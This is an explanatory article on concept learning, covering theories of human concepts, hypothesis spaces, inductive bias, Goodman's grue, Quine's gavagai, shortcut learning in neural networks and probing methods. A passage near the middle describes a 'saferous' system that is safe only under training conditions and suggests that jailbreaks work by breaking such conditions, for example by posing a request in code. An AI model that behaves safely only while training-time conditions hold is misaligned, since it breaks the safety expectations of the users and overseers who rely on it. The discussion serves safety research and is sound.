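# Concept learning in AI systems and how it bears on interpreting what a model has learned

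## What is a concept, and when has a machine learned one?

Concept learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a computer program learns to tell members of a category from non-members, usually from examples. A child learns "dog" from the dogs that adults point out, and a spam filter learns "spam" from emails that users have marked. Psychologists studied the process first, and computer scientists then adopted the term for one of the basic problems of machine learning. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers, in the words of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, "learn patterns and form associations based on data".

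Concept learning matters for AI because engineers do not write a modern system's distinctions into it by hand. They supply examples and a training procedure, and the system learns to divide its inputs in a way that nobody chose directly. Researchers then have to find out which distinctions it learned. The system's behavior in situations unlike its training depends on those distinctions, so AI safety researchers have taken an interest in a topic that psychologists developed.

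### Dividing up cases

A concept, at its simplest, is a way of dividing cases into those that fall under it and those that do not, sharply or by degree. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1976) counted such division among the most basic functions of all organisms, because it lets them treat different stimuli as equivalent when they could tell a virtually infinite number apart. What an organism learns about one member of a category can then be applied to others. In an example from Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, someone who learns that one projector has a halogen bulb will expect the same of the next projector.

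In 1956, Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin gave the classic description of concept learning as the search for, and testing of, attributes that separate examples of a category from non-examples. Machine learning makes this idea exact. Let X be the set of all possible inputs. The target concept is a function c that assigns to each input x in X the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The learner receives labelled examples, which are pairs (x₁, c(x₁)), …, (xₙ, c(xₙ)), and picks a function h from its hypothesis space, the set of concepts it can consider. It has learned the concept to the extent that h(x) = c(x) on inputs that were not among the examples. For a concept that holds by degree, the function returns a number between 0 and 1.

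Restricting the hypothesis space can greatly reduce the number of concepts a learner has to consider. Suppose the cards in a pack vary in four attributes (colour, shape, number of figures, number of borders), each with three possible values. There are 3⁴ = 81 different cards, and every subset of them is a possible concept, which makes 2⁸¹ concepts, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A learner that considers only combinations such as "red and square" can either require one of the three values for each attribute or ignore that attribute, so its hypothesis space has only 4⁴ = 256 descriptions. Even then, several descriptions will usually fit a handful of labelled cards.

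Choosing the input space X can be as hard as choosing the concept c. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an online essay on what this framework offers to AI safety, raises this problem for moral concepts. The inputs might be written descriptions of decisions, but someone could have a function that judges such texts accurately and still not know how to build an autonomous system that acts morally.

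### Four accounts of what a concept is made of

Two learners can agree on every card and still store the concept in different forms. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several forms for human concepts. The differences show up mostly in unusual cases, which also cause trouble for machines.

The oldest proposal is that concepts are definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes this classical theory as holding that a concept consists of simpler concepts that give necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. Smith and Medin (1981) stressed a further assumption, that the mind holds one summary for a whole class, such as birds, with no separate entries for robins, chickens or a pet canary. The theory is attractive because the same list of conditions explains how people acquire a concept,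 how they apply it and what it refers to. But such definitions have rarely been found. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and no replacement has won general agreement.

Definitions also leave many experimental results unexplained. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, even though a definition would make all members equal. Rosch found in 1973 that people consider robins and sparrows very good examples of birds, and penguins and ostriches poor ones, though nobody doubts that a penguin is a bird. Psychologists call this typicality. People are also quicker to confirm that more typical members belong to a category, so they confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than that a plum is. Thompson Rivers University's *The Elements of Cognition* reports research in which people were asked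 repeatedly about borderline items, such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil, and changed their answers up to 22% of the time.

Prototype theory, which starts from these findings, holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties that go with the category. No single property has to be present in every member. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the idea in six experiments. In some of them, subjects listed the attributes of items whose typicality other people had already rated. The items rated most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. On this account, a robin is a typical bird because it shares many attributes with other birds, not because it is common. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* explains that robins fly, sing and nest in trees, as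 many birds do, whereas penguins swim expertly and have wings like fins. The theory does less well when people reason carefully. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. The theory also explains combined concepts poorly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, but they don't expect this of pets or fish in general.

In exemplar theory, the learner stores individual cases instead of a summary and compares new cases with them. In the best-known version, the generalized context model, similarity to a stored case decreases with distance, and the probability of calling something a bird is its summed similarity to stored birds divided by its summed similarity to everything stored. This works well for categories made up of separate clusters. Spoons, for example, tend to be either large and wooden or small and metal, so their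 average, a medium-sized spoon of mixed materials, resembles hardly any real spoon. But the theory's predictions depend on the measure of similarity, which has to come from outside the theory.

A fourth group of researchers holds that concepts work like the terms of a scientific theory. Even a young child has a rudimentary theory of biology, in which hidden properties rather than looks make an animal a dog. This explains the answer about the raccoon. But on this view, a concept's content depends on everything else the thinker believes about the subject. No two people believe all the same things, so it is hard to say when two people share a concept, let alone when a person and a machine do.

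Many philosophers now suspect that people use several of these forms for different purposes. Even if they do, the choice of form matters because it can change what a concept covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a prototype of "cat" leaves out highly unusual cats that a biological theory of cats includes. Both forms include every ordinary cat.

### Concepts as regions of a space

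Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, described prototypes geometrically in a 2000 book. A conceptual space has axes for the qualities by which people compare things, such as weight, temperature or pitch. An object is a point in the space, and a concept is a region. Colour needs three axes: hue, which is circular; saturation, from grey to vivid; and brightness, from black to white. The concept "blue" is a region of that space.

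Gärdenfors also proposed that natural concepts are convex, meaning that whatever lies between two members is also a member. In a space with straight axes, if x and y are in the region, then so is every point λx + (1 − λ)y with λ between 0 and 1. Any shade between two blues is blue, for example, but "blue or orange" makes a poor concept because a shade between a blue and an orange may well be neither. The middle of a convex region can serve as the concept's prototype, or most typical member. Conversely, if each point is assigned to the nearest of a few prototypes by ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

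On this view, learning a concept is mostly a matter of acquiring the axes. Children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until they are about five. Once they can tell the two apart, drawing a boundary is comparatively easy. A new axis can also leave an old boundary unclear. Until aeroplanes arrived, land ownership was in practice a region on a flat map, and nothing in the concept determined how far up it extended. Courts and legislatures had to decide, and they settled on a limited height.

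### What a neural network computes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which can be thought of as very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into f(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and f is the simple function. The last layer gives the output, such as the probability that the picture shows a bird or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

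An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which suggests applying Gärdenfors's picture to networks, although nobody has chosen the axes and few of them need correspond to a quality that people would name. A representation is the pattern of activations by which the network encodes something about its input. If a certain combination of activations is high for pictures with feathers and low for pictures without them, it represents feathers.

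Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs by different internal computations have the same loss, even if only one of those computations resembles a person's reasoning.

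### Sorting, representing and using

The statement that a network "has the concept of a bird" is ambiguous. It may mean that the network correctly sorts pictures into birds and non-birds, which researchers can check with new pictures. It may mean that the network represents the concept, so that something in its activations tracks whether a bird is present. Or it may mean that the network uses this representation to produce its answer. To test for use, researchers have to alter the representation, changing as little else as possible, and see whether the output changes as it should.

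A well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows that a system can sort cases correctly without using a representation of the concept. It may make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it good to get its queen out early. The program divides the available moves much as a player with that maxim would, and anyone who predicts its play on that basis will do well. Yet its programmers may know that it contains no representation with that content. The early queen moves might result from a rule that scores positions by, say, the number of squares under attack. In that case, the prediction is likely to fail in an unusual opening where an early queen move attacks few squares.

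In a 2021 paper that AI Impacts excerpts, McGrath and colleagues probed the internals of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, for a broad range of human chess concepts. They showed where in the network these concepts are represented and when they appear during training. This is good evidence that AlphaZero represents the concepts, but it does not establish that AlphaZero uses those representations to choose its moves, because a network can carry information that does not affect its output.

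Philosophers disagree about which of these facts amounts to having a concept. Some identify concepts with abilities, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The more common view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. Michael Dummett, who favored the ability view, objected that a mental representation is one more item whose meaning needs explaining. Defenders of representations reply that abilities alone cannot explain how people come to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Researchers can study a network without settling this dispute, provided they do not treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

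With people, it is fairly safe to infer one ability from another. Someone who sorts birds well in a quiz will probably sort them well in a forest, because human minds resemble each other. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* casts doubt on making the same inference about machines. Scientists have long had to ask whether animals, infants and patients with brain injuries have concepts, and their methods are available for AI. But according to the talk's abstract, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

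### Concepts that nobody can define

A mismatch between a machine's concept of a bird and ours is mostly a nuisance, but much more depends on concepts such as well-being or rights. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about such concepts in "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI", a paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. Sotala starts by observing that a sophisticated autonomous system may have to base its behaviour on them. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, these concepts "cannot be given an explicit formal definition", yet the system must somehow acquire them if it is to behave as people want.

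An early reader found it contradictory to talk of specifying a concept that nobody can define. In the comments on *My new paper*, the post that introduced the work, Sotala replied that a rigorous definition means a set of necessary and sufficient criteria, whereas specifying a concept can also mean building a system that can learn it. Another commenter compared teaching somebody about the moon by describing it very precisely with teaching them by pointing at it.

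Pointing works only if the learner generalises from the examples as the teacher would. Sotala hoped this might be achievable. The paper reviews evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. If that is right, engineers might build AI systems that follow similar rules and could come to learn similar concepts. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, describes a later project of Sotala's that rested on the same reasoning: an AI system has to understand human values in order to respect them, and for that it needs concepts like ours. On this reasoning, shared concepts are necessary for good behaviour but don't guarantee it, since a system could represent well-being accurately and act on something else.

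The paper names four major challenges. The first is that human thought is embodied. A person's concept of a dog may include the feel of its fur and the movement of throwing it a ball, which a program without a body lacks. The second is that human cognition retains traces of evolution. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had raised a related worry in 2012. They noted that sharing derives partly from an inherited disposition to reciprocal altruism, so an AI given the same lessons as a child might not arrive at the same concept. The third challenge is that concepts are social, and people keep adjusting them together, as the courts did with ownership of the air above a farm. The fourth is to compare the conceptual representations of humans with those of AI systems, which is necessary to tell whether the approach has worked.

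There has been progress on that last point, though by a different route from the one Sotala proposed. Large language models learn by predicting text, and their designers made no particular effort to copy the brain's rules for forming concepts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave such models a reverse dictionary task, which requires inferring a concept from its description. The models could do this, and the representations they formed predicted human judgments and aligned well with patterns of human brain activity. These results are evidence on whether models represent concepts as people do, but testing whether those representations affect what the models do would require intervening on the representations.

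## Why do training examples not settle which concept is learned?

Any set of examples of one concept is also a set of examples of others. Suppose engineers want a network to pick out Soviet tanks in photographs. The photographs differ in the type of tank (Soviet or American) and the weather (sunny or cloudy), so there are four kinds. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible concepts. The training set happens to contain only Soviet tanks in sunshine, labeled "yes", and American tanks under cloud, labeled "no". These labels don't determine the answers for the other two kinds, so 2² = 4 of the 16 concepts fit all the data.

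| Concept | Soviet, sunny (in training) | American, cloudy (in training) | Soviet, cloudy | American, sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sunny | yes | no | no | yes |
| Soviet and sunny | yes | no | no | no |
| Soviet or sunny | yes | no | yes | yes |

A thousand more photographs of the kinds already in the training set would still fit all four concepts, and so would photographs held back from the same collection for testing. Two new kinds of photograph would rule out every concept except "Soviet". A Soviet tank under cloud, labelled "yes", eliminates "sunny" and "Soviet and sunny", and an American tank in sunshine, labelled "no", eliminates "Soviet or sunny". Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin.

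The tank example comes from a story that AI researchers have told for decades, though it probably never happened. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell it as a parable in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their version, the US Army built a network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks, and it did so well with so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that it was sorting the pictures by brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects many versions of the story, none of which leads back to a primary source. They disagree about the decade, the type of photograph and even whether all the pictures contained tanks. The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting there that a tank-detecting network had only learned to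 tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right.

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues that his laboratory had once trained a classifier to tell types of bugs apart on microscope slides. The laboratory had made the slides for different types on different days, and the size of the bubbles in them varied with the day. The classifier achieved remarkably high accuracy by using the bubbles. This account is a recollection from a conversation, but it comes from someone whose own laboratory was involved.

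Taylor and colleagues would like a classifier to detect that its training set contains no Soviet tanks under cloud, and to request labels for such cases from the user. In a similar method called active learning, the program keeps all the hypotheses that still fit the data and requests labels for cases on which they disagree. In the paper's example, it requests a label for an American tank in sunshine. The label rules out "sunny" but not "Soviet and sunny", so the program would also have to request one for a cloudy Soviet tank. The practical difficulty is that the program can select cases to test the role of weather only if its hypotheses include weather or a closely related variable.

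### Why a learner needs a bias

The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit all the examples so far. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in the 1970s. The table above shows a complete version space. Its narrowest member is "Soviet and sunny", its broadest is "Soviet or sunny", and the others lie in between. A program can therefore keep track of a huge version space by storing only its narrowest and broadest members. Each new example removes the hypotheses it contradicts. When all the remaining hypotheses agree about a new case, the learner can classify it safely, provided the labels are correct and the original hypothesis space included the target concept.

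Mitchell argued that a learner whose hypothesis space contains every possible concept cannot classify anything it has not already seen. For any unlabelled case x, each hypothesis that fits the data and includes x has a counterpart that is identical except that it excludes x. The counterpart fits the data equally well, and it is in the hypothesis space because every possible concept is. So exactly half of the hypotheses that fit the data include x, and half exclude it. In the table, each of the last two columns has two yeses and two noes.

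Restricting the hypothesis space can settle cases that the examples leave open. In the pack of 81 cards from the previous section, suppose a learner considers only combinations such as "red and square". It sees two cards that belong to the concept, one with one red square and one border, and the other with two red squares and two borders. Every combination that covers both cards also covers a card with three red squares and three borders, so the learner can accept that card without having seen it. A learner that considered all 2⁸¹ concepts would still have 2⁷⁹ left after the same two examples, and half of them would exclude the card.

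The restricted learner can go beyond its data because of its inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner choose one concept over another that fits the same data. Mitchell defined it more formally as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the examples, the learner's answers can be deduced. Here the assumption is that the concept is a combination of required values. If the concept is really "one or two figures", the learner will wrongly accept the three-square card with the same confidence.

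*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the argument to functions with more than two outputs. In its example, a function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these examples, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible outputs. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, but the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three examples, and it sends 0 to 9.

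Calling f(x) = x simpler does not settle the choice. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that simplicity, if it means a short description, depends on the language of the description, and that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. Requiring the learner to choose from a small family of functions does not settle it either. The straight lines and the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² each form a family of 361 members, but a learner restricted to one family would do badly if the true function were in the other.

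Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot supply the right bias, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures, each born to compute some function, that survive a day only if they give the right answer to that day's input. Suppose the first generation contains every function in equal numbers. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have answered those three correctly, but they do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection can pass on and sharpen a bias, but some bias has to be there at the start. In nature, one probably was, because molecules form some simple arrangements far more often than complicated ones.

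### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for everyday predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), a book based on lectures he gave in 1953. His best-known example uses an invented word, "grue". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The second statement, however, implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue, although no emerald has to change colour.

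David Hume held that people make predictions out of habits formed by past regularities. Goodman thought this true but nearly empty, because it leaves open which regularities count: "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." For example, every word his audience had heard him say had come before the last sentence of his lecture, but he hoped nobody would therefore expect this of all his words.

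The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that doesn't make "grue" more artificial than "green", because which definitions mention a time depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" cover blue things observed before t and green things not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as "observed before t and grue, or not observed before t and bleen".

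Goodman answered that people are justified in projecting "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that they have long used it, and not "grue", to make predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this entrenchment could be a historical accident. It also discusses the evolutionary reply that green things look alike to us because recognising them helped our ancestors survive. This explains where the bias came from but does not show that it will keep working, since all our ancestors lived before t, when animals that sorted by grue would have done equally well. Scorzato adds that a solution must do more than rule out "grue", because the riddle applies to scientific theories in general.

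For people, entrenchment may settle the question in practice because we share it, but a machine may not share it. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told the tank story in 1992 and called it a legend, concluded that a network would share our sense of a reasonable generalisation only if it also shared the brain's size, architecture and socialisation. That now looks too strong, because the language models Xu and colleagues tested share none of these and still form representations that predict human judgments. Such agreement is still not logically guaranteed.

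Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of grue for AI safety. Suppose that engineers train a system only on safe responses. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system, and define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise". Every response in the training set was both safe and saferous, so the same training could equally well have taught the system to be saferous. E could be as ordinary as every request being written in prose, which a user could make false by sending a request in code. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get language models to ignore their safety training, work this way. The argument shows that training could produce a saferous system, but not that this is likely. The likelihood depends on the system's inductive bias, which can't be determined from the safe examples.

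*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies Goodman's riddle to test results and warns that an average score can hide differences that matter later. In the tank example, if a test has equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, a network that learned "Soviet and sunny" and one that learned "Soviet or sunny" both score 75%. The first labels Soviet tanks on cloudy days as American, and the second labels American tanks on sunny days as Soviet. Anyone deciding where to use a network needs its score on each kind of photograph.

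### Rabbits and rabbit parts

An emerald dug up after t would distinguish green from grue, but Willard Van Orman Quine described a case in which no example would help. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is working out an unknown language, and a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life or to attached rabbit parts. These are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would assent in exactly the same situations under any of the three meanings. A linguist who chooses "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

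Pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that may not reveal whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". The answer should be yes if it means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist also had to translate the word for "same", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as", and then the answer is yes either way. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, lists Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor among the philosophers who have proposed counterexamples to Quine's claim, and Crispin Wright among those who have offered patches, so the dispute remains unresolved.

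In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) apply Quine's argument to language models. They argue that a model's fluent English is not enough to establish that it means what we mean by its words, and that researchers should look for a shared conceptual structure underneath. In the terms of the previous section, two systems can sort every case alike and represent different concepts. Whether that matters for safety depends on what else the systems do with those concepts. For example, "rabbit" and "attached rabbit part" pick out the same scenes, but counting rabbits and counting their parts give different totals, unless the number words change meaning too.

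### Weighing the concepts that fit

Children seldom take "rabbit" to mean a rabbit part, and after a few examples they usually have the right idea. Bayesian models try to explain how so little evidence can be enough. The learner gives each hypothesis h a prior probability, P(h), and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if h is correct:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(examples | h) × P(h)

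The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum added the assumption that a teacher picks the examples at random from the members of the concept. Hypotheses that all fit the examples can then fit them to different degrees. If a hypothesis h has |h| members, each has a probability of 1/|h| of being picked, so n examples that all fall under h have a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger hypothesis therefore raises the likelihood of the smaller one relative to the larger. Tenenbaum called this the size principle.

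In Tenenbaum's number game, concepts are sets of whole numbers up to 100. Suppose the examples are 2, 4, 8 and 16. There are 50 even numbers, so "even numbers" has a likelihood of (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. "Powers of two", counting from 2, has only six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so its likelihood is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. Before priors, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1 in favour of "powers of two", up from about 8 to 1 after the first example, because four random even numbers are very unlikely to all be powers of two. A learner who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more probable would still end up favouring "powers of two" by about 48 to 1. People behave roughly as the model predicts. When Tenenbaum showed them 16 alone, they thought many different numbers might belong, but after 16, 8, 2 and 64 they mostly accepted other powers of two.

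A learner that uses the size principle still needs a bias. The list "2, 4, 8 and 16" is also a hypothesis, and because it has only four members, its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". The learner will favor "powers of two" only if it gives arbitrary lists a low prior. A learner that gave every possible concept the same prior and ignored how the examples were chosen would give even odds on every new case, like Mitchell's unbiased learner.

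The assumption about sampling can also mislead. Suppose that the four kinds of tank photograph are equally common in the world, and that a learner takes the Soviet photographs in its training set to be a random sample of the concept. "Soviet" covers two kinds and "Soviet and sunny" only one, so each photograph doubles the odds in favour of "Soviet and sunny", and after 20 photographs the odds are over a million to one. But the photographs were sunny because of the photographer's schedule, not because of the concept. A learner can infer a great deal from the pattern of its examples if it is right about how they reached it, but if it is wrong about this, it can become almost certain of the wrong concept.

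### Which concepts neural networks prefer

A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, its training procedure and whatever it learned before, rather than from a prior that someone wrote down, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the bias is. To explain why networks succeed, we have to explain why, of all the functions that fit the training data, training so often finds one that also works on new data. Textbooks often cite a theorem that networks can approximate any function, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this explains little, since histograms can do so too.

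Part of the answer seems to be a preference for simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Someone who tried settings at random until one fitted the data would therefore probably find one of these simpler functions. It is still an open question whether the same is true of the training methods engineers use.

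A preference for simplicity helps when the intended concept is the simplest one that fits, but brightness is simpler than the shape of a tank. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues tested this preference by training networks on pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. The digit and the vehicle both predicted the label perfectly, and the networks learned to use the digit, which is easier to recognise. When the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to chance even though the vehicles still predicted the label.

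The digit in that experiment is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in training but isn't part of the intended concept. Researchers call reliance on such a feature a shortcut. Another standard case is a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. In the usual data set, about 95% of the water birds appear on water. The few exceptions are evidence against the shortcut, but networks tend to use it anyway. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether the learning algorithm or the data is at fault in such cases. They propose a comparison with an ideal predictor that has unlimited computing power, favours short programs and has access to all the information its builders have. If even this predictor would make the same mistake, a better algorithm won't help, and the engineers need to supply more data or state their assumptions.

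Some famous examples of shortcut learning are weaker evidence than they seem. Rane and colleagues mention a system that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that the researchers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice the fault. The same essay argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail as the one in the tank story did. Engineers routinely brighten and darken training pictures at random, which makes overall brightness a poor guide to the label. They also tend to start from a network already trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object in a million pictures, and such a network has a strong bias towards edges and shapes. In one comparison the essay cites, an older type of classifier identified horses by a copyright watermark, while a neural network used the horse itself. Subtler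 shortcuts still occur, and the same network may have identified aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

Children tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape, but image networks of the 2010s appeared to go by texture. In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, then a standard network, chose it 22% of the time. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture could therefore learn shapes, but texture had been enough to predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

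Later models are closer to people on this test. A much larger network that Google researchers described in 2023 chose shape 87% of the time. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2025) found that models combining an image network with a language model lean towards shape more than their image networks do alone. Changing the wording of the question could shift the models' choices, though more easily towards texture than further towards shape. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) questioned the original diagnosis, arguing that a picture with two right answers shows which cue a network favours but not how much it depends on either. When they removed shape, texture and colour separately, they found that the older networks had relied mainly on local shape (small edges and contours), and that newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably.

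## How can one tell from inside a network which concepts it has?

Researchers can often work out what a network has learned from its answers to unusual pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. This depends on somebody thinking of the right picture, so other researchers examine the network's activations. Some start with a concept they can name, such as stripes, and search the activations for it, while others look for patterns in the activations first and then try to name them. Either approach can show that a network represents a concept, but researchers have to change the activations to show that the network uses it.

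### Probes and random labels

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a network's activations. They leave the network itself unchanged, run it on pictures with and without stripes, and record the activation h that each picture produces at some layer. They then look for a list of weights v and a constant b such that

v · h + b > 0 for pictures with stripes, and v · h + b < 0 for the others.

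The product v · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a layer has only two units, the probe has learned v = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, and a picture produces h = (3, 1). The score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 2 = 0.6, which is above zero, so the probe classifies the picture as striped. The logistic function converts this score into a probability of about 65%. The list v is also a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as activations move in that direction. A probe for more than two categories has one list of weights for each, stacked in a matrix A, and its output is softmax(Ah + b), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

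High accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. They therefore compared probes' accuracy on real tasks with their accuracy on control tasks. In one experiment, the real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

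| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units, itself a small neural network, also got almost 93% of the random labels right, so its success with parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Researchers usually limit such probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

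Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe predict part of speech because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs.

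*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the control task. "Love" is a noun in some English sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, so the task may be too easy and too unlike language to be a fair comparison.

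Random labels also don't reveal a more serious problem, which is that a probe can detect a different concept that often occurs with the intended one. If most photographs of horses show a pasture, a probe can do well on "horse" by detecting pasture. It will still do badly on random labels, because pasture doesn't predict those, so it will be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question.

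### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned probes into a tool for people with little knowledge of machine learning. To check whether an image network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things. In some of the experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of random pictures, and its direction v, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector for stripes. For each zebra picture, the method then calculates how quickly the network's zebra score z would change if the activation moved slightly in that direction:

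S = ∇z(h) · v

Here ∇z(h) lists the rate at which the zebra score rises with each activation. If those rates were 0.5 and 1.0 in the two-unit example, S would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.1, and a step of 0.01 towards stripes would raise the zebra score by about 0.011. The final result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures for comparison, and accept a concept only if the resulting fractions differ reliably from one half. In widely used networks, they confirmed that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. They also sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, apparently because the vector reflected what CEOs wear.

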